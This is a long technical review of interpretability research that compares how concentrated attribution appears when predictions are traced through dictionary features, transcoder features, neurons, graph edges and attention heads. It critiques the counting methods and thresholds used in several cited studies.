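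Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for plural nouns, and a wider one has separate features for plural people and plural objects. On "The parents", only the plural-people feature is active, and it can receive all the attribution that the general feature did, so attribution on that prompt stays as concentrated. Averaged over sentences about people and sentences about objects, however, the attribution is divided between the two features. If the wider dictionary instead splits the general feature into two that overlap, such as "plural" and "plural noun at the start of a sentence", both can be active on the same prompt and divide the attribution there too.

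Splitting a feature can raise or lower the number of features that score above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1, a feature with a score of 3 that splits evenly becomes two features at 1.5, so the count rises from one to two. A feature with a score of 1.5 that splits evenly becomes two at 0.75, so the count falls from one to zero.

Sarkar and Deka compared dictionary widths on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They scored each feature on 200 passages of general text by multiplying its activation by the gradient, taking the absolute value and averaging. They call a feature causally active if its score is above a fixed threshold.

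| Features in the dictionary | Causally active | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.0% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

Over the whole range, the width grows 64-fold, but the number of causally active features grows only 4.35-fold. The number of features active on more than one token in 10,000 grows 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. Most of the additional features therefore either are almost never active or have little effect on the output when active.

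The participation ratio stayed at about 280. If every feature had split into two equal halves each time the width doubled, it would have doubled six times, to about 18,000. The features with the largest scores evidently did not split this way. The count grew mainly through features with moderate scores, which have little effect on the participation ratio because it squares each score.

The count falls by almost half, to its lowest point at 65,536 features, before it rises. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to feature splitting, as in the example where two halves both end up below the threshold. This is plausible but untested, because they had not saved the feature directions needed to compare dictionaries and could only look at how similar the scores were. A simpler possibility is that some of the unevenness is ordinary variation between training runs, since each width is represented by only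 one trained dictionary and the count dips again at 262,144. Sarkar and Deka's confidence intervals can't capture that variation because they come from resampling the features within each dictionary.

The growth rate also depends on the threshold. Before running the analysis, Sarkar and Deka set the criterion that the count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds, but it did so at only three. The count grew 21-fold at a tenth of the original threshold, 12-fold at three tenths, and between 3.1-fold and 4.4-fold at the original threshold and the two stricter ones. In these results, growth is slow only for features with fairly large scores. In an appendix, however, they report growth of 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with 12-fold growth at three tenths.

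L0, the average number of features active on a token, has an even bigger influence. The dictionaries in the table have similar L0 at every width. When Sarkar and Deka used the standard released dictionaries, whose L0 varies, the number of causally active features rose from 328 at the smallest width to 28,801 at the largest, an 88-fold increase. In another test, they kept the narrowest dictionary's output directions but used a random matrix in place of the part that decides which features become active. Nearly all of the features then became active, and the count rose from 328 to 3,040. Comparisons between dictionaries of different widths are therefore of little use unless L0 is also the same.

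These counts don't measure the size of a circuit for a particular task. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against 56 features from Marks and colleagues' agreement circuit in one layer of Pythia-70M. When they scored features on agreement sentences, the top 5 percent included 55 of the 56. On general text, the ranking recovered only 4 percent of them. Arora and colleagues found no significant difference in circuit size between Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. This doesn't contradict Sarkar and Deka's finding that their count falls by half over the same range.

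The extra features in a wider dictionary also might not reappear if someone repeated the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. At every width, they kept 64 features active on each token. They counted a feature as stable if the other run had a feature with closely matching input and output directions.

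| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Even in the narrowest transcoder, most activations come from features that the second run did not reproduce, and the proportion grows with width. Two runs could therefore produce the same n90 for a prompt from largely different features. Neurons don't have this problem, since they are part of the model itself. The number of stable features may also be related to the number of neurons. It levels off with width, reaching about 22,000 in the widest transcoder, while the layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. In most of these transcoders, more than half of the stable features closely match a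 single neuron.

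## Transcoder features and the graphs built from them

Transcoders let researchers calculate how strongly each feature drives later ones and how much it affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues use this to build an attribution graph, which traces one prediction from the prompt's tokens through intermediate features to the logits. How concentrated attribution looks in such a graph depends on both the number of features and the number of steps in its paths.

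### Building the graph for one prompt

The method extends an earlier one by Dunefsky and colleagues. It starts with an ordinary run of the model on the prompt, which fixes the attention weights and normalization scales. This run also determines which features are active at each token position and how much of each MLP output the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes that represent the unreconstructed output, and the output logits.

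One backward pass from each feature or logit then gives all of its incoming edges. The pass treats the attention weights and scales as constants and skips the MLP blocks, because the features replace them. The remaining computation between two features is linear, so contributions add up.

Most features are inactive on any one token, which keeps the calculation manageable. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, but on average only 88 are active per token. Even so, the graph of a short prompt can have millions of edges.

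Fixing the attention weights leaves part of the computation out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the logit, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. The model probably did so because the word followed the first "Aunt". A graph can therefore look simple because it omits the harder part of the computation, which set the attention weights.

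### Influence over all paths

An edge covers only one step. To credit a feature for what it does through later features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the edges entering the same node. Each node's inputs then sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes from node s. The matrix A² adds up all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ adds up all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum over paths of every length:

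B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence on a logit is the corresponding entry of B. If the graph has several logits, the method averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

An example graph has three nodes: an embedding E, a feature F and a logit L. F gets all of its input from E. L gets +3 from F and −1 from E, so by absolute value F's share of L's input is 0.75 and E's is 0.25.

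| Target | A, from E | A, from F | B, from E | B, from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

E's influence on L is 0.25 through the direct path plus 1 × 0.75 through F, for a total of 1. F's influence on L is 0.75.

The direct edge from E lowers the logit, but the calculation drops its sign. If one feature contributes +10 to a node and another −9, they get 53 and 47 percent of the credit, even though the net contribution is only 1. Counts based on influence are therefore closer to Oskin's absolute counts than to the net ones. (Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative.)

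### Why longer paths spread the credit

The influences in the example add up to 1.75, which is also the mean path length. The direct path has one step and a weight of 0.25, and the path through F has two steps and a weight of 0.75, so the mean is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75.

The two numbers are equal in every graph of this kind. A random walk can start at the logit and move backward, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share of the current node's input. The walk ends when it reaches an embedding or error node, since these have no inputs. It can visit each node only once, and the probability that it does is the node's influence on the logit. The sum of these probabilities is therefore the expected number of nodes visited after the logit, which is also the expected number of steps.

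Influence has no fixed total, because every node along a path gets credit. Suppose a prediction depends on one token through a single chain of features. If the chain has one feature, the embedding and the feature each have an influence of 1, and n90 is 2. If it has six features, seven nodes each have an influence of 1, and n90 is 7, even though the credit still follows a single route.

In simple cases, dividing the effective number of nodes by the mean path length corrects for this. If a prediction depends equally on W separate routes of ℓ steps each, then Wℓ nodes each have an influence of 1/W. Their effective number is Wℓ, and dividing by ℓ gives W, the number of routes. In real graphs, routes overlap and differ in strength, so the result is only a rough estimate of the number of routes.

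Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a cross-layer transcoder and from a set of per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case. On an analogy about capital cities, the mean path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph. These averages cover only paths that start at token embeddings, whereas total influence also includes paths that start at error nodes. If the totals differ in the same proportion, total influence is 1.6 times as large in the per-layer graph.

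Much of the difference comes from features that repeat across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in layer 1. Repeating a feature may help preserve its information, because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks older information relative to newer information unless later layers amplify it.

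### How many nodes hold the influence

To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by influence on the logits and keep the highest-ranked ones until they reach a chosen share of the total influence, 80 percent by default. They prune edges in a separate step. The number of nodes kept is the same kind of count as n90, with influence as the measure of contribution. They report four cut-offs for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

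| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score falls because it treats pruned nodes as unexplained error.

The influence on this prompt is concentrated in a few nodes, with the rest spread thinly over many. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 80 percent of the influence adds 28 nodes, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 99. The node count is therefore very sensitive to the cut-off. It rises two and a half times between 80 and 90 percent, whereas Oskin's net count changed by only about a fifth over the same range.

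Several of the remaining nodes may play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different capitalizations or contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into "supernodes", an even coarser unit. In their simplified diagrams, they show only a handful of supernodes and leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but that they consider uninteresting, so a diagram with six boxes is not evidence that six units account for the prediction.

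The nodes can also differ between prompts that produce the same output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specialized as the transcoder grew, which is another instance of feature splitting.

### The neuron baseline

Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons, but only after setting all activations below a threshold to zero. For the graphs, they chose a threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features in their smallest dictionaries. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat thresholded neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability combined.

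This test used thresholded neurons. Thresholding discards part of each MLP block's output, which introduces an error that the full set of neurons does not have. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement by keeping full activations and ranking the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did not test neurons this way, so their result does not establish that a graph of unthresholded neurons would need more nodes for the same share of influence.

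A single threshold for all layers may also be a poor choice. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activation needed to rank among a layer's strongest neurons grows by an order of magnitude from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3. In such a model, one threshold would remove too much from the early layers or too little from the late ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead keep a fixed number of neurons in each layer.

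### Whether the shorter routes are real

A cross-layer transcoder can shorten a path by merging repeated features, but it can also do so by skipping a step that the model really takes. Its training objective does not distinguish between the two. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues put on an active feature is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖d‖ · z)

where z is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d joins the feature's output vectors for all layers into one long vector. Once a feature is active, writing to further layers costs little. Four output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, not 4, and the tanh function levels off at 1 in any case. A second feature in a later layer would incur a penalty of its own. Training therefore rewards early features that produce the outputs of later layers directly.

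A toy model illustrates the problem. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and its task is to detect when a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The last neuron is 1 only when both pairs differ.

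Each of the five neurons is active on a quarter of the 16 possible inputs, so a dictionary that copied them would have 1.25 active features on average. A cross-layer transcoder can be sparser by memorizing the inputs. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, it can use the first-layer feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. This feature writes the correct values of e and g to the first layer's output and the correct value of i to the second layer's. Twelve such features, one for each input that activates any neuron, reconstruct both layers perfectly with only 0.75 active features on average. In practice, a cross-layer transcoder trained on this toy model under enough sparsity pressure does learn to leave its second-layer features inactive.

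The resulting graph wrongly shows i coming directly from the inputs, when in the model i depends on e and g. Setting e to zero on the input above lowers i from 1 to 0 in the model, but the graph predicts no change because it has no edge from e to i. A per-layer transcoder benefits less from a shortcut, because it needs an active second-layer feature to produce i. However, that feature could still respond to the original inputs instead of e and g, so a per-layer transcoder can also give the wrong route.

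The route matters even when the graph predicts the right output, because the shortcut fails on unfamiliar inputs. If a is 2 instead of 1, the model still gives g = 1, while the memorizing feature doubles and gives g = 2. In realistic problems, the number of combinations to memorize doubles with every added input. This probably limits memorization, but a dictionary with millions of features can still memorize many common cases. Still, merging several layers into one feature is often useful, as long as those layers only amplify something the model has already computed.

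Real models have no known circuit to check a graph against. The cross-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt may skip a step. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model works this way.

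They also made the same changes to internal activations in the original model and the replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their errors in the size of the response were smaller at first but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. Cross-layer transcoders did not appear less faithful overall in this test, although an average over many changes could easily miss a skipped step in one circuit.

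Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for shortcuts in the weights of two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features whose input directions were less similar to those of any neuron in their layer tended to write more of their output to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The same pattern could arise if a feature correctly combined the computations of neurons in several layers, since it would then not closely match any single neuron.

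### Features that copy single neurons

Many transcoder features are nearly the same as individual neurons, although comparing a transcoder graph with a neuron graph assumes that their units are different. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They count each neuron in a gated MLP as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because its strong positive and strong negative activations correspond to different input directions.

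The table gives results for some of their 13 public transcoders at a threshold of 0.6. The first two columns of figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two give the share of feature nodes that are neuron features in attribution graphs pruned to the 25 most influential features per token.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Graph nodes, early third | Graph nodes, late third |
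|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 27% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 11% | 38% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers, a graph of transcoder features therefore consists largely of units that could also appear in a graph of neurons. Differences in concentration between the two graphs are more likely to come from the early layers, where fewer features match a neuron.

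The two graphs would still differ in size, because a neuron feature is usually active on only some of the tokens that strongly activate its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the layer's 32 strongest. The feature can therefore leave out some of the neuron's unrelated uses, which removes nodes from the feature graph.

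The threshold of 0.6 is generous, because a feature that mixes two neurons with perpendicular directions in equal parts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and would count as a neuron feature. The result also depends on the layers chosen. Averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features account for between 14 and 59 percent of activations at a threshold of 0.7.

### How much the other features matter

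Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that many of the remaining features are products of the training procedure, partly because neuron features are more likely to reappear in a second training run. Neuron features made up 7,600 of the 9,800 stable features in the transcoder with 32,000 features, and 10,500 of the 22,000 in the transcoder with one million.

Those transcoders keep a fixed number of features active on each token. The result was very different with JumpReLU, another common design, which gives each feature its own activation threshold. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most stable features were therefore not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what those features are.

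Their second argument uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how an MLP block's output responds to small changes in its input. At a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original block's. The similarity was the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the other features. Across the late layers, an equal number of the strongest neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

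This is good evidence that neuron features account for most of the transcoder's match to the block's local behavior. However, the test favors them because the block's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies an active neuron reproduces one of those terms almost exactly. The test also measures only the effect of small changes, not of removing a feature altogether.

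Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them cut accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski later used the same selection rule to find 87 features in a transcoder for that layer, and removing their contributions cut accuracy to 30.6 percent. Here the computation looks more concentrated in neurons, since removing 87 features lowered accuracy slightly less than zeroing 28 neurons.

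Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched neurons. Removing those alone lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent, and removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect. But removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter, at least when the 63 are missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude instead that the 24 are probably artifacts of incomplete training.

### Where features capture more than neurons

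The clearest example is Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B, where transcoder features did far better than neurons. But the advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the best feature matched the right phrase in 21.7 percent of cases for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, but in only 2.6 percent for a standard one.

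It also depends on the model. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token. Neurons in these small MLPs matched the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases. Learned features may therefore be less necessary for representing specific phrases in models with many more neurons.

The other example is the prediction "red" when Gemma 3 4B translates a Russian word. Three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word, but none is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". The pruned graph from one transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Two of these were mixtures of neurons. Combining the output vectors of four neurons gave cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78 with the two features' directions, compared with 0.73 and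 0.58 for the best single neuron.

These features are easier to interpret than the neurons, but they do not make the prediction look much more concentrated, because the graph has several "red" features in place of three neurons. The result also depends on the transcoder. In the graph from a different public transcoder, the only related features were close copies of the same three neurons, one of which still combined "red" with "transparent".

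### A model with known units

In an ordinary model, a mismatch between features and neurons could mean that either one is the wrong unit. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a model whose neurons can serve as a reference. It is a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also easier to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell which passages activated it 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

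Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed the number of active features or the training method, which supports using transcoders instead of SAEs to recover a model's own units.

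Many of the neurons still had no close match among the transcoder's features, even though the transcoder had the same form as the block, could have copied it exactly, and had a reconstruction error of only 1 percent. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a graph's nodes correspond to the units the model uses.

Circuits in this model are small when neurons are the units. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", setting all but 11 neurons to zero preserved 95 percent of the probability of "eat". In 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same level, with a median of 12. The design makes small circuits more likely, because at most 40 neurons are active on any token across the five layers.

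Korznikov and colleagues also compressed the middle MLP block into a dense block with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the original's output with an error of 7.8 percent. When a given neuron in the sparse block was active, about 20 neurons accounted for 80 percent of the average activation in the dense block. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's activity. If attribution follows activation, credit that belongs to one neuron in the sparse block would be spread over about 20 in the dense block, even though the two blocks compute nearly the same function.

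## Counting edges instead of nodes

A list of influential nodes doesn't show how they connect. Edge attribution divides each node's credit among its connections, so a prediction that depends on a few dozen nodes can still take thousands of edges to describe.

Ameisen and colleagues score the edge from node s to node t as

edge score = (share of t's input that comes from s) × (influence of t on the logits)

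The share is the normalized absolute edge weight, and a logit's influence is its probability. In the earlier example with an embedding E, a feature F and a logit L, F has an influence of 0.75 and gets all its input from E, so the edge from E to F scores 0.75. The direct edge from E to L scores 0.25. The two scores add up to 1, which is E's influence.

The same holds for every node, because all of a node's influence leaves through its outgoing edges. Counting edges therefore splits each node's score into parts, none of them negative, so a graph's n90 cannot be lower for edges than for nodes.

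A transformer can have far more edges than nodes. N nodes in a fixed order have up to N(N − 1)/2 edges, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the maximum number of edges. The smallest GPT-2 has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to prune the model's connections, gives it about 32,000 edges. The count depends on whether a head's queries, keys and values are treated as one target or three. With the embedding and the logits as two extra nodes, there are 11,611 edges if each head is one target and 32,491 if it is three.

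### Few nodes with many edges, and the reverse

Suppose all the credit for a prediction starts at one embedding and passes through two layers of features to the logit. In one graph, each layer has ten features, and every feature in the lower layer feeds every feature in the upper layer equally. In another, each layer has twenty features, connected in twenty separate chains.

| | Ten per layer, all connected | Twenty separate chains |
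|---|---|---|
| Influence of each feature | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| n90, nodes | 18 | 35 |
| Number of edges | 120 | 60 |
| n90, edges | 90 | 54 |

The connected graph looks more concentrated if one counts nodes, and the chains look more concentrated if one counts edges.

Graphs with different wiring can also have the same node scores. If every lower feature in the second graph fed all twenty upper features equally, each node would keep the same influence, but n90 for edges would rise from 54 to 320. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits by their edges for this reason.

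*MIB* (2025), the benchmark on which Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods, measures nodes and edges on one scale by counting a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a component's output has d coordinates, each coordinate counts as 1/d of those edges. On this scale, circuits of edges do much better than circuits of nodes. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain attribution patching scored 0.08 with edges and 0.45 with nodes (lower is better).

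Some of that gap comes from measuring circuit size as a share of edges. In the smallest GPT-2, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3 percent of the model's 32,491 edges. Four of the ten circuit sizes in the benchmark are 1 percent of the edges or less, which is too small for a circuit of whole nodes to include even one such head. A circuit of edges can include only the head's few important connections.

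### Pruning a graph's edges

Ameisen and colleagues first prune the graph to the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence. They then score the edges among the remaining nodes and, by default, keep those that account for 98 percent of the total score. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though both figures depend on prompt length. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

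Pruning nodes already removes most of the edges, because an edge disappears when either of its ends does. The ratios above therefore do not mean that influence is 50 times more concentrated in edges than in nodes. Suppose a graph has 5,000 nodes and an edge between every pair, or about 12.5 million edges. Keeping 500 nodes leaves about 125,000 edges, a 100-fold reduction before any edge is pruned for its own low score. A total reduction of 500-fold would leave 25,000 edges, so edge pruning contributes only a factor of five.

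The thresholds also differ. The node step keeps 80 percent of the influence, and the edge step keeps 98 percent of what remains, so an 80 percent threshold for edges would remove many more of them. A fair comparison would apply the same threshold to the nodes and edges of the full graph.

The connections predict real effects reasonably well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how later features changed. The size of the change in a later feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on it in the graph.

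### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues tested edges between neurons on the subject-verb sentences. They scored each edge by multiplying the source neuron's share of the target neuron's activation by the target's credit. This score has the same form as the one for transcoder graphs, except that it keeps its sign.

To limit the computation, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 edges among them on each example. They kept the edges with the largest scores and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. With about 100,000 edges kept, faithfulness was above 80 percent.

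The 100,000 edges are more than 20 percent of the candidates, not 10 percent as Arora and colleagues say. Ten percent would be correct if all 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs of neurons were candidates, but influence only runs forward through the model, so at most half of them, or 500,000, can be edges. Neurons in the same layer also do not feed one another, which lowers the count further.

The figure of 100,000 is also not a minimum. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when Arora and colleagues selected neurons directly, and 200 neurons have at most 19,900 edges among them. The test does not show that the 100,000 edges would be enough by themselves, because Arora and colleagues define ablation as setting whole neurons to their means, not cutting single connections. Removing an edge therefore affects the result only if a neuron is removed with it.

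The experiment is more informative about how to score edges. A direct effect is the influence one neuron passes straight to another, including through attention. A total effect also includes influence that travels through neurons in between, so it credits the same influence to several edges. In a chain of ten neurons, only nine pairs have a direct effect, but all 45 have a total effect. Ranking edges by direct effect gave better circuits than ranking them by total effect or by integrated gradients.

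### How many units supply one neuron

Oskin counted the edges into individual neurons of the GPT-2-style model. At a given position, the amount that an earlier unit supplies to a neuron is

activation of the earlier unit × (its output vector · the neuron's input direction)

with an adjustment for normalization. Counting with signs, about a dozen earlier neurons and attention channels reach 90 percent of a neuron's net input. Counting by absolute value, it takes many thousands, or about 1,000 times as many.

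Oskin compares this ratio with a ratio of about 20 at the model's output and concludes that cancellation is far more severe at a neuron's input. However, the 20 appears to be the ratio of opposing to net contributions, whereas this ratio compares counts. At the output, the absolute count was about 450 times the net count, so the ratio of counts at a neuron's input is only about twice as large.

A neuron's activation depends on the earlier units that contribute most to it. Removing the top eight reduced the activation to 34 percent of its original value, while removing eight random earlier units left it unchanged.

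Oskin also followed the edges backward from a prediction, starting with the 53 units that make up 90 percent of the net logit. Adding the main units that feed each neuron, then the units that feed those, expands the set to 336 units and finally to 736, or 1.6 percent of the model. The growth stops because the neurons share many of their inputs and each receives input only from units below it. The search also ends at attention channels, whose inputs come from other token positions.

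This graph would have about 3,500 to 5,900 edges, out of some 270,000 possible pairs. In the models Oskin tested, attention channels make up between a third and three fifths of such graphs, which would leave roughly 300 to 490 neurons among the 736 units, each with edges from a dozen suppliers. The number of edges grows in proportion to the number of nodes, not its square, but only because the count is signed. Using absolute values would give each neuron thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' edge scores use absolute values, which may help explain why tens of thousands of edges survive their pruning.

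Choosing units by following the edges did not preserve more predictions than choosing them by direct contribution. Oskin kept only the units in the backward graph, replaced everything else, and found that this preserved 60 percent of 150 predictions. Keeping the same number of units with the largest direct contributions preserved 65 percent. On an earlier sample of 28 predictions, the backward graph had seemed clearly better, preserving 54 percent compared with 32 percent for direct contributions.

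### Attention heads inside the edges

Attention channels are nodes in Oskin's graph, but a transcoder graph has no nodes for attention. Its nodes are features that each work at a single token position, and attention heads carry the features' effects to other positions. Each edge is a sum over every route from one feature to another, and each step of a route either passes through a head or stays in the residual stream.

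The number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With twelve heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual connection), so six layers have about 4.8 million routes, not counting the different positions a route can visit. A graph with few edges can therefore hide a large amount of attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use shorter edges to show each head's contribution. They put SAE features on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighboring layers, so an edge can pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. The attention part of the edge then splits into one term per head. The drawback is that features no longer replace the MLP blocks, so effects that pass through those blocks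 are not linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

Where a head attends can also be attributed to pairs of features. Before normalization, an attention score is the product of two sums, one over the features at the attending position and one over the features at the position it attends to. The score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms, so the number of terms again grows with the square of the number of active features.

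This fills the gap in the "Aunt Sally" graph, which did not show why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally". The main terms pair features at the second "Aunt" with features for names in general and for aunts' and uncles' names. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. Some of the apparent spread across heads therefore comes from other heads compensating for the intervention.

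Heads can also carry a distinction that is hard to see in the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic features on the word "banana" feed a later feature that represents whether the statement is plausible. One group of heads carries this edge when the color fits, and another group carries it when the color does not. Scaling the output of just one of these heads reversed the answer.

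Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured how many heads an edge depends on by freezing one head at a time and recording how much of the edge disappeared. They did this for GPT-2 and for a version they had trained further to use as few attention links as possible, where a link connects two token positions within one head. The sparse version kept 0.22 percent of its links active, and its prediction loss was almost the same as the original's (about 3.50, compared with 3.48).

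The table shows the reduction from sparse training, measured in heads and in links. The circuit figures also include OLMo-7B, a larger model.

| Needed for 90 percent of | Heads | Links |
|---|---|---|
| An edge between two features | 3.4 times fewer | 16.1 times fewer |
| The model's preference for the right answer | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer | 5.4 to 97 times fewer |

The same change to a model can therefore look much larger when measured by the number of links than by the number of heads. This is expected, because training penalized links and not heads. But the number of heads can also fall sharply for a particular edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the connection from the features for "large" to the logit for "small" in the sparse version, compared with more than forty in the original.

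### Models trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the number of connections by making the weights themselves sparse. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Their nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer takes input from or adds output to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that takes input from one coordinate and adds output to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Unlike attribution edges, these edges are part of the model and do not change with the prompt.

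Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model trained on Python code to the same loss. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when all other nodes stayed at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss.

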